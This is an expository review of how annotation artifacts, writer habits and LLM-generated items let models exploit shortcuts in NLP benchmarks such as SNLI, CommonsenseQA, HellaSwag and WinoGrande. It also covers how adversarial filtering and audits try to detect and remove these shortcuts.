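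Holding back part of the training split for development protects the test split, but the development questions then have the same topics and answer patterns as the training questions, so they favour versions of the system that rely on memory. Teney and colleagues note that some researchers have found such a split good enough for deciding when to stop training, even though it can't predict the test score.

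A development split should differ from the training split in the same way the test split does, but share no topics with the test split. CommonsenseQA's concept split meets this standard because each of its three parts has its own source concepts. QAMPARI does not, because its development and test splits are random halves of one pool and contain the same relations. A developer who compares many versions of a system on the development split will tend to pick one that happens to handle those relations well, which will somewhat inflate its test score. CommonsenseQA 2.0 keeps only the training topics separate, so its development and test splits may share topics. 20Q has no development split, so tuning a model requires holding out some of the 815 training questions.

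For a benchmark like VQA-CP, a separate development split would not be enough if the designers made it by the same rule as the test split. A model that merely reverses the training frequencies would do well on both. Teney and colleagues recommend using several pairs of training and test splits that differ in kind and degree. They also want developers to report how the same trained model does on questions held back from the training split, where reversing the frequencies will fail.

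### What separation leaves in place

If the topic labels match what the questions are about, separating topics stops a system from recalling an answer about the same topic from the training split, but the system can still use cues that work for any topic. For example, it can answer "no" to "Can it fly?" and usually be right, since most things can't fly.

De Bruyn and colleagues checked for such cues by removing the topic from the prompt. The largest model's F1 fell from 82.5% to 59.4%, and they conclude that it had used knowledge rather than patterns in the questions. A program that always answers "yes" gets almost the same score, which fits their conclusion. However, a model that used some cues in the questions could also get nearly the same F1. If 55% of its "yes" answers were right and it answered "yes" to 65% of the questions where that was correct, its F1 would be 59.6%. It would answer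 63% of all questions correctly, compared with 58% for always answering "no". The large drop makes it very likely that the model used the topic, but it doesn't rule out that cues in the questions also helped.

A model can also do fairly well on new topics without knowing the facts reliably. Talmor and colleagues took 60 development questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0 and wrote 276 variations on them. For a question about whether a bird has three wings, they added versions asking whether it has any wings and whether it has only one. T5-11B got 68.8% of the individual questions right, but it got every version of a question right only 11.7% of the time. With an average of 5.6 versions per question, a model whose errors fell at random would do so about 0.688^5.6, or 12%, of the time. Getting one version right apparently made T5-11B no more likely to get the others right, which is evidence against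 its knowing facts such as how many wings a bird has.

Separating topics doesn't separate the question writers, either. In CommonsenseQA 2.0, 55 players wrote more than 85% of the questions, and because the game assigned topics at random, each player probably wrote questions in all three splits.

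## How do the habits of question writers survive a clean split?

The same people, following the same instructions, usually write the questions for all three splits, so their habits end up in all three. Suppose the writers of a true-or-false benchmark often make a statement false by adding "never", and the word appears in 9% of the false statements and 3% of the true ones. If half of all statements are true, a statement containing "never" is false 75% of the time. This pattern holds in every split, whatever the topic. Removing duplicates and separating topics therefore don't stop a system from learning it in training and using it in the test.

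### Judging a sentence without its premise

In natural language inference, a system is given a premise and a hypothesis, each usually one sentence, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) was the first full demonstration that a system can often do this without seeing the premise. Working at the same time, Adam Poliak and colleagues found similar patterns in several inference datasets.

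Gururangan and colleagues studied two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. In both, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MultiNLI's come from many kinds of text. The researchers trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

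The classifier got 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where always guessing the most common label would get about 35%. It did almost as well on the second set, even though that set has kinds of text that don't occur in the training split. The habits evidently came more from the task of writing hypotheses than from the subject matter, so holding out subjects would not have removed them.

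The writers seem to have had a few quick methods for each label:

| Label | Common method | Telltale words |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | replace a specific word with a general one, or an exact number with a vague one | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least |
| Might be true | add a plausible detail, a cause or a purpose | tall, sad, first, favorite, because |
| Definitely not true | deny something, or name an activity that rules out the one in the photo | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

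"Cat" is on the list probably because many of the photos show dogs. Length was a cue too. In SNLI, 60% of the definitely true hypotheses had seven words or fewer, while the median length of those that might be true was nine. Writers apparently made many true hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three sample hypotheses: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The first generalises the premise, the second adds a purpose and the third swaps the activity. Crowdworkers then made the same kinds of changes thousands of times.

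To find out whether better models used the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into items that the premise-blind classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). They tested three strong models that were given both sentences. The best model got 86.5% of all SNLI items right, but 93.4% of the easy ones and 72.7% of the hard ones. On the first MultiNLI test set, it got 87.6% of the easy items and 64.1% of the hard ones right.

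Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that earlier scores had overestimated their ability. The gap supports this, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would get every hard item wrong, so a score of 72.7% also shows that the model made real use of the premise. The score is still an imperfect measure of ability without cues, because cues lower it by misleading the model on hard items, and some of these items may be hard for other reasons, such as a doubtful label.

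Pretraining narrowed the gap between items that fit the question writers' habits and items that went against them, but didn't close it. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) looked for phrases that usually appeared with one label in SNLI's training split, such as "in this picture", which appeared with "definitely true" 96.4% of the time. It called a test item easy if all such phrases in it pointed to the right label, and hard if they all pointed to a wrong one. A true hypothesis about "a gentleman with no chest hair" is hard, for example, because "no" usually signals a contradiction. InferSent, an older model without RoBERTa's kind of pretraining, got 97.2% of the easy items and 58.9% of the hard ones right. RoBERTa got 98.9% and 75.8%.

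### Story endings and missing passages

The Story Cloze Test, designed to test commonsense knowledge, is closer to question answering. A system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him. In the right ending she "found this charming, and gave him a second chance", and in the wrong one John "was happy about being rejected".

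The designers took more care than most. The same crowdworker wrote both endings to a story, so a system couldn't tell them apart by recognising two writers' styles. Both endings had to use a character from the story and make sense on their own. The designers also tried nine simple methods, all of which scored about as well as guessing.

The classifier in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) nonetheless chose the right ending 72.4% of the time without access to the stories, within 2.3 points of the best system of the time. It used only the length of each ending, short sequences of words (with most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech) and sequences of four characters. The same person writes differently when making up an ending that doesn't fit the story. Right endings had more pronouns and adjectives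 and more often contained "and". Wrong endings more often began with a name, ended with a noun and used negative words such as "hates".

The official training split couldn't have taught the classifier this contrast directly, because it contains only complete stories with their original endings. Schwartz and colleagues trained on the development split, which has both right and wrong endings. A system trained only on the original stories might still have got some help, because the right endings are a little closer in style to the original endings than the wrong ones are. The original endings average 11 words, the right ones 8.75 and the wrong ones 8.47. Original endings also start with a name least often, and wrong endings most often.

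Schwartz and colleagues also tried their method on COPA, the earlier set of questions about causes and effects, where it scored only 53.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. COPA's designers had told writers to be as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. The low score suggests that simple instructions can prevent some artifacts, but it may also reflect COPA's smaller size, which gave the classifier less to learn from.

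Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested what reading-comprehension models could do with only the question or only the passage. They trained and tested each model on data in which the other part was random. These are some of the results for the benchmarks that have one score each:

| Benchmark | How the designers got the questions | Both parts | Question only | Passage only |
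|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who-did-What | a program removed a name from a news sentence | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | a program removed a name from a news summary | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | a program removed a word from a story | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| SQuAD (F1) | crowdworkers wrote them | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

SQuAD, the benchmark that people wrote, held up best. The findings about SNLI and Story Cloze probably differ because their writers had to produce something different. SQuAD's answers are stretches of text from the passage, so its writers never had to make up a wrong answer or write a sentence to fit a label. Habits of phrasing that can reveal a label can hardly reveal a particular date in a passage that the model hasn't seen.

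The other three benchmarks show that questions generated by programs also contain patterns. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised facts about the people in Who-did-What, which uses real names. CNN, which replaces names with neutral markers, did better. On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with questions made from templates, a model given only the passage answered more than half of the questions correctly on 14 tasks. But not every such success is an artifact. Each question in the Children's Book Test is a sentence with a gap, and a reader who knows English can often fill the gap without the rest of the story.

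### Splitting the questions by writer

Question writers have personal habits as well as habits common to everyone who does the same task, and a few people can write most of a benchmark. In CommonsenseQA, 10 of the 122 writers wrote more than 85% of the questions. Talmor and colleagues accepted only writers whose questions passed a check at least 75% of the time. Such screening is common because it improves quality, but it leaves much of the writing to a small group.

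Recognising a question's writer can help a model if that person's answers follow a pattern. For example, each CommonsenseQA writer made up one wrong option per question, so a model that had learned how a particular writer makes up wrong options could rule that one out. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for such effects in CommonsenseQA, MultiNLI and OpenBookQA, a benchmark of school science questions. It used the smaller version of BERT throughout.

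They first added the writer's identity to each item as extra text. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6 to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain was not statistically significant. They also trained BERT to identify each item's writer. It recognised CommonsenseQA's five most productive writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but scored below 0.5 on MultiNLI's.

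In their third experiment, the training and test items came from different writers. For each benchmark, they chose five groups of five people who had written few items. For each group, they trained BERT on everyone else's items, tested it on the group's items, and compared the result with that from a random split of the same size.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy with new writers, five groups |
|---|---|
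| OpenBookQA | −12.4 to −23.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MultiNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The five OpenBookQA groups have only about 45 to 130 questions each, but their results all go in the same direction. The CommonsenseQA results are too noisy to conclude much from, because each group wrote at most about 100 questions and repeated runs of the same comparison typically differed by seven to eleven points.

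A drop could also mean that the new writers' questions were harder. To check, Geva and colleagues held out the work of one productive writer at a time, then moved 10, 20 or 30% of it into the training split, keeping the size of that split constant. If the questions were just harder, training on a few of them should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MultiNLI.

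Questions by the same person may share topics as well as style, which could explain part of such a gain. This is plausible for OpenBookQA, where each question starts from a science fact, but less likely for CommonsenseQA, because Talmor and colleagues found that sharing concepts between the splits made the questions harder for BERT. The CommonsenseQA gain is therefore fairly good evidence that BERT learned something about how each person writes.

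Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions. For a benchmark with ten main writers, this would make the test score depend on whose questions are in the test split. When Geva and colleagues held out CommonsenseQA's top five writers one at a time, the results ranged from 3.8 points below a random split to 7.7 above it.

Splitting by writer also doesn't remove habits that all the writers share. On MultiNLI, BERT did about as well on new writers as on familiar ones, although the premise-blind classifier had revealed plenty of artifacts in the dataset. With 380 writers all given the same instructions, the cues were shared across writers.

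### Should any single word predict the answer?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for what counts as an artifact. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / |Y|

Here xᵢ is the feature, y is any label and |Y| is the number of labels. Film reviews with the word "amazing" are usually positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also occur in a negative or sarcastic review, and works out the meaning from the whole text. Gardner and colleagues argue that all such simple correlations are spurious in a test of language understanding.

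They model the writers' habits as a kind of selection. Imagine a writer who starts from a balanced stock of sentences, half of them positive, and throws away each negative sentence containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the sentences with that word, the writer keeps all the positive ones and a share 1 − r of the negative ones. The positive share is then

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

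If r is 0.5, two thirds of the sentences with "amazing" are positive. Nobody writes questions this way, and Gardner and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but the model shows why collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove the skew. A larger dataset only brings the observed share closer to two thirds.

To find such words, they use a standard test of a proportion:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

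In this formula, n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without an artifact. Suppose a word occurs in 400 SNLI items and half of them have the label "contradiction". With three labels, p₀ is 1/3, so

z = (0.500 − 0.333) / √(0.222 / 400) = 0.167 / 0.0236 ≈ 7.1

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, which requires a strict z threshold of about 5, and this word would clearly pass it. If the word occurred in only 40 items and half of them were still contradictions, z would be about 2.2, which could easily be due to chance. For a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, a designer could treat each option as an item and set p₀ to 1/4.

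The test finds many more words than earlier methods did, including "to" and "for", which occur slightly more often with the label for hypotheses that might be true. But if a word is common enough, almost any difference is statistically significant. A word that occurs 100,000 times would exceed the threshold if 34.1% of its occurrences had one label, and a system that used this pattern would be less than a percentage point more accurate than guessing.

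Gardner and colleagues therefore also checked whether models respond to the words. They gave a model trained on SNLI a single word in place of a sentence pair. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it with 50 weakly associated ones. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the strongly associated words, by 14.7 points for "definitely true", 12.5 for contradictions and 7.9 for "might be true". One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may differ in size in full sentences.

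Their analysis also suggests that unrelated personal habits tend to cancel out as the number of writers grows, but habits that come from shared instructions do not. They recommend, among other things, prompting writers with pictures or random words instead of sample sentences, and using different procedures for the training and test questions. Using different procedures would address the problem with splits most directly, because habits a system learned in training would then be less likely to help it on the test.

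Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that making every feature uninformative is neither enough nor desirable. Schwartz had worked on both the Story Cloze and the SNLI studies, so this is not the objection of someone who doubts that artifacts exist. The argument that it is not enough uses four training phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
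| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A system can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, designers would have to balance pairs of words, then longer combinations. If they balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, nothing in the text would predict the labels, and no system could learn the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the bad cues and keep the useful ones. They add that filtering out the items that increasingly strong models solve easily pushes a dataset towards the point where nothing predicts the labels.

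Their other objection matters more for tests of world knowledge. People rely on default assumptions, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra or that someone who gets a gift is happy. These assumptions are correlations with exceptions. A benchmark balanced to remove them would need as many examples where the elephant is shorter than the zebra as examples where it is taller, and knowing the usual facts would not help a system answer correctly.

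This is a good objection to full balancing, but Gardner and colleagues ask only that single features be uninformative, and a dataset can meet that condition and still require world knowledge. For example, the Winograd pair about the trophy and the suitcase favours neither object as the answer, but a reader still has to know that large things don't fit into small ones.

Whether a correlation should be removed depends on where it comes from. "Cat" is correlated with contradiction in SNLI because of the photos and the writers' methods, whereas elephants are taller than zebras outside the benchmark too. The z-test can't distinguish these cases, so designers have to judge each one. The worry about losing knowledge applies mainly to models that learn it from the benchmark. If a model learned about elephants in pretraining, balancing the training split won't erase that knowledge, although the model's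 score on a balanced test split may not reflect it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models few or no training examples and put the effort into large test sets. Models would then have less chance to learn the habits of a benchmark's question writers.

### When models write the questions

Language models can now write benchmark items faster and more cheaply than crowdworkers, but they have habits too. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three models write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using the instructions given to its crowdworkers. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent for each combination of training and test writer.

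| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on crowdworkers (SNLI) | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The label could be guessed from the hypothesis alone more often when one of the models wrote it than when a crowdworker did, and most often when GPT-4 did. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. It is an easy way to contradict a photo caption, since few people in photos are swimming, but a system that learns the phrase can label these hypotheses as contradictions without reading the caption.

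Checking the labels would not have revealed that GPT-4's items were much easier to guess than SNLI's human-written ones. Proebsting and Poliak examined 300 items from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

The models also reused words from the sample sentences in their instructions, as the crowdworkers seem to have done. For example, "someone" and "catch" were signs that Llama 2 had written a hypothesis for the "might be true" label. A follow-up study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), found that a simple classifier that saw only the ten most informative words could label more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly. On SNLI, it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

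Using one model to write the training split and another to write the test split would help only partly. BERT trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored 96% on GPT-4's test hypotheses and 73% on Llama 2's, which is still about twice what guessing would give. BERT trained on the crowdworkers' hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's test items (88%) than on the crowdworkers' own (72%). GPT-4 apparently used the same methods as people, but more consistently.

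These models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a carefully edited benchmark today. More recent studies find similar habits in multiple-choice questions. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes faults in questions that a model wrote for data science courses, including right options that were much longer than the others and questions where only the wrong options contained a negation. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), several models wrote wrong options for existing questions. Their options resembled each other but were generally unlike the ones people had written.

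If models share habits, one model may recognise wrong options that another model, or an earlier run of the same model, made up. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives a little evidence of this from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Without seeing the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right answer 38.1% of the time when it had written the wrong options itself, compared with 27.4% for the original options. With only 113 questions, this difference could be chance. If it is real, zero-shot testing would not prevent it, because the model already has the habit and does not need to learn it from a training split.

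## How do designers find and remove shortcuts before release?

People and models both have habits that show up in the questions they write, so many designers test the finished questions on a program that lacks the ability they want to measure, and remove or rewrite the ones it gets right. This is called adversarial filtering when designers train the program on the benchmark's own questions. A program trained this way can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. But designers can't tell from its correct answers whether a question is easy because of a shortcut or because the program has some of the relevant knowledge.

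### Setting aside questions that a search can answer

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) presents ARC, a benchmark of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from real school tests for pupils aged about 8 to 13. The team used two simple programs to sort the questions.

The retrieval program searched 280 gigabytes of web text for the question together with each option in turn, and chose the option that produced the best-matching sentence. The co-occurrence program measured how strongly words or phrases are associated, as some of the early COPA systems did, with a formula called pointwise mutual information:

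PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within the same ten words. Suppose x and y each occur in one in a thousand ten-word stretches of text. By chance, they would occur together in one in a million. If they actually occur together in twenty in a million, the ratio is 20, which is a strong association. The program chose the option whose words had the highest average association with the words of the question.

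Both programs correctly answered a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because the web has many sentences like "Air pressure is measured with a barometer". Both failed on a question about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the collection uses that wording, and "mineral" often occurs near the wrong option "hardness". The 2,590 questions that both programs missed form ARC's Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 form its Easy Set.

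Seven other systems got between 36 and 63% of the Easy Set's test questions right, but only 20 to 27% of the Challenge Set's, where none was significantly better than guessing. Part of this difficulty comes from how the questions were selected, because nearly all of these systems began with a similar search and so tended to fail on the same questions. When Clark and colleagues gave the retrieval program a new collection of 14 million science sentences, it got 20.3% of the Challenge questions right, which is worse than guessing. They think some of the same wrong options turned up in both collections.

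They estimate that the new collection mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge questions. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) also found that simple searches returned irrelevant sentences even though the collection often contained enough supporting text. The systems therefore scored low largely because they failed to find and combine available facts.

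This sorting doesn't separate shortcuts from knowledge. A program that finds the sentence about barometers has found the fact the question asks for, so the Easy Set can test world knowledge too. Some hard questions must also have ended up in the Easy Set by luck, because with four options, at least one of two programs guessing independently will be right on 44% of questions.

### Replacing wrong answers that are easy to spot

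Designers who write new questions can generate many wrong options and keep the ones that a classifier finds hard to reject. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced this procedure for 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. One question begins with a woman taking a seat at a piano on stage. The right ending comes from the video's real caption (she nervously sets her fingers on the keys), and a language model wrote the three wrong ones. The filter chose them as follows:

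1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and the filter starts with nine of them.
2. The filter randomly assigns 80% of the questions to training and trains a classifier on them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each of the other questions, it takes two wrong endings that the classifier finds less convincing than the real one. It replaces them with unused endings that the classifier finds more convincing.
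4. It repeats this with a new random division until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four small models that used only features of style, such as an ending's length, the predictability of its words and its use of common words. Its accuracy fell from around 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then checked the questions and discarded gibberish. People got 88% of the finished questions right, and the best model of the time got 59%.

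BERT soon reached 86.7%, mostly by learning which words a machine tends to use. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed this by training and testing it on damaged versions of the questions. Without the beginning of the story, BERT still got 74.8% right. With the beginning intact but the words of each ending shuffled, its score fell by less than ten points. With no beginning and shuffled endings, it got 60.4%, slightly more than the earlier best model got on the intact questions.

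Fixing this required a better language model to write the wrong endings, as well as a stronger classifier. When Zellers and colleagues ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's language model, but dropped below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT. A filter can only choose from the wrong endings it is given, and BERT could recognise too many of those that the older language model wrote.

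The new benchmark, HellaSwag, therefore used GPT to write the endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and has 70,000 questions in total. After training on the benchmark, BERT got 47.3% right, compared with 95.6% for people. Half of the test questions concern activities or subjects absent from the training split, and BERT scored about five points lower on these than on the rest.

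The human check partly undid the filtering. Just after filtering, BERT was at chance (25.5%) on the questions from video captions, but people got only 60% of them right. Crowdworkers then replaced generated endings that seemed realistic, and the designers kept the questions that workers agreed on most. This raised human accuracy to 94%, but also raised BERT's to 51.7% on the test split. Apparently, many endings that people can easily reject are also easier for a classifier to reject.

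HellaSwag's difficulty also depended on how strong a model was used to filter it. In a trial on the WikiHow questions, before any human checks, the larger BERT got about 41% right when it had filtered the questions itself, and 63% when the filter was the smaller BERT, which has a third of the parameters. Zellers and colleagues expected stronger models to find new patterns eventually, and recommended building a new version each time that happened. But they estimated, by extrapolating from existing models, that human-level accuracy would take 100,000 years of computing on one graphics processor unless algorithms or hardware improved.

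*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions that give the beginning of a text and four possible endings, then removed everything but the endings. With the full questions, Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, got about 92% right. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when only the endings were left. This figure includes unchanged wrong answers, so it overstates how many questions the models could solve that way. OLMo 2, an open model of the same size as Qwen 2.5, fell from about 87% to 65% without the beginning of the text, where guessing gets 25%. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right from the endings alone.

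The wrong endings explain much of this. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with human ones. Gemini found utterly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of the questions. In one, the advice for improving the colour of a car seat is to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Gemini also found grammar or spelling mistakes in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, but in only 24.1% of right endings. The filter had removed only the flaws that BERT could detect in 2019, and newer models can detect many of those that remained.

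Length is another cue. Llama 3.2, a Meta model with one billion parameters, chose the right ending 72% of the time when it was the longest and 59% otherwise. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method, since the average probability of a word tends to rise as a text gets longer.

Chizhov and colleagues turned their checks into a program, BenCheck, that designers can run on other multiple-choice benchmarks. It compares the lengths and positions of right and wrong options, looks for bad grammar, and measures how well a model does without the question. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, Google's Gemma 3 got 86.4% right with the questions and 77.1% without them. On WinoGrande it scored 49.8% without them, which is about chance. This is little evidence that WinoGrande's filter worked, because the options are single words that give few clues without the sentence they complete.

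### Removing the most predictable questions

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) removed whole questions with an algorithm called AFLite. They couldn't easily replace wrong options, because both options are names or things in the sentence. They started with 77,000 questions from crowdworkers. To vary the topics, they had each writer include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Other workers then checked the questions, and about 53,000 passed.

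The designers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these, which they then discarded, and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers (an embedding). AFLite works on these lists:

1. It trains 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 questions, to predict which option is right.
2. Each classifier predicts the answers to all the questions it didn't train on.
3. Every question gets a score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
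4. AFLite removes the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. It repeats all this until fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75 or fewer than 10,000 questions remain.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers are not trained on a given question. If 45 of them answer it correctly, the question scores 0.9 and is a candidate for removal. If 30 do, it scores 0.6 and stays.

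The filter kept 12,282 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the distribution of embeddings for questions whose answer was the first option with that for questions whose answer was the second. Filtering reduced the difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence along the main axis of variation) from 2.53 to 0.12. Removing questions at random left it at 2.51, and a filter based on single words reduced it only to 2.42, so the pattern wasn't one of telltale words.

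In one of the removed pairs, a monkey enjoys some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A system can work out what "them" refers to by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey enjoys, and "dull" with the thing he ignores. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a bias of the dataset, and it does let a system answer without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. But it is also an everyday regularity that animals and people like what excites them. A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether it used that regularity or only matched the words.

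RoBERTa got the original paper's best score, 79.1%, after training on the full training split, most of which the filter had rejected. Given only the words around the blank, it scored exactly 50%. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the 9,248 training questions that had passed the filter, it did no better than chance, but it got 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the full training split.

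RoBERTa therefore learned something from the rejected questions that also worked on the filtered test. These questions may have been clear examples of the task, which a model needs before it can learn from harder ones. Or they may have contained patterns that the filter had weakened in the test split without removing them. Elazar and colleagues got weak results with fragments of WinoGrande sentences, which supports the first explanation. But tests on fragments can't detect a pattern that links both halves of a sentence, as in the pair about the monkey.

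Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested AFLite more thoroughly in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. The ideal filter would search all sufficiently large subsets of the data for the one on which a trained classifier does worst on held-out items. There are too many subsets to try, so AFLite approximates this by removing the most predictable items step by step. They applied it to SNLI, where the hypothesis alone often reveals the label, and used embeddings from three different models. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on each version. ESIM is an older model.

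| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 86.0 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The random subset is as small as the set filtered with RoBERTa, so having less training data explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. Filtering in repeated rounds also matters, since RoBERTa still got 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable items in one step with a single model. Even the strictest filter left some artifacts, because a model that saw only the hypotheses got 48.5% right, well above the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels.

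They also trained models on a larger filtered set of 182,000 items for other tests. On sentence pairs where the first sentence contains all the words of the second but doesn't imply it, RoBERTa got 94.1% right after training on the filtered items, 56.6% after training on an equally large random subset, and 88.4% after training on all 550,000 items. Filtering brought no such benefit on items that need world knowledge or common sense, where RoBERTa got 53.9% right with the filtered items, 56.4% with the random subset and 51.8% with the full set. Filtering the training data seems to have made RoBERTa rely less on shared words, but it didn't make the model better at using world knowledge.

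### Training on the test split as an audit

AFLite's classifiers receive the whole question, so a question may be predictable because the underlying model understands it. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, developed an audit that tries to separate understanding from shortcuts. They work on visual benchmarks, where a system is supposed to answer using a picture or video, and their audit gives the model no images.

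They divide the test questions at random into five parts and fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a small language model, on the text and answers of four of them. They then score it on the fifth, and repeat this until every question has been in the held-out part once. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For questions with a numerical answer, it depends on how close the answer is. The measure is

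Δ = held-out score after training − zero-shot score

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Held-out, after training | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions selected because they need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (videos on many subjects) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
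| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated Δ before rounding.)

The model's prior knowledge raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels its effect. The difference then reflects what the model can learn from the other test questions. It can learn a lot from VSI-Bench, because programs generated most of the questions from templates and over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one.

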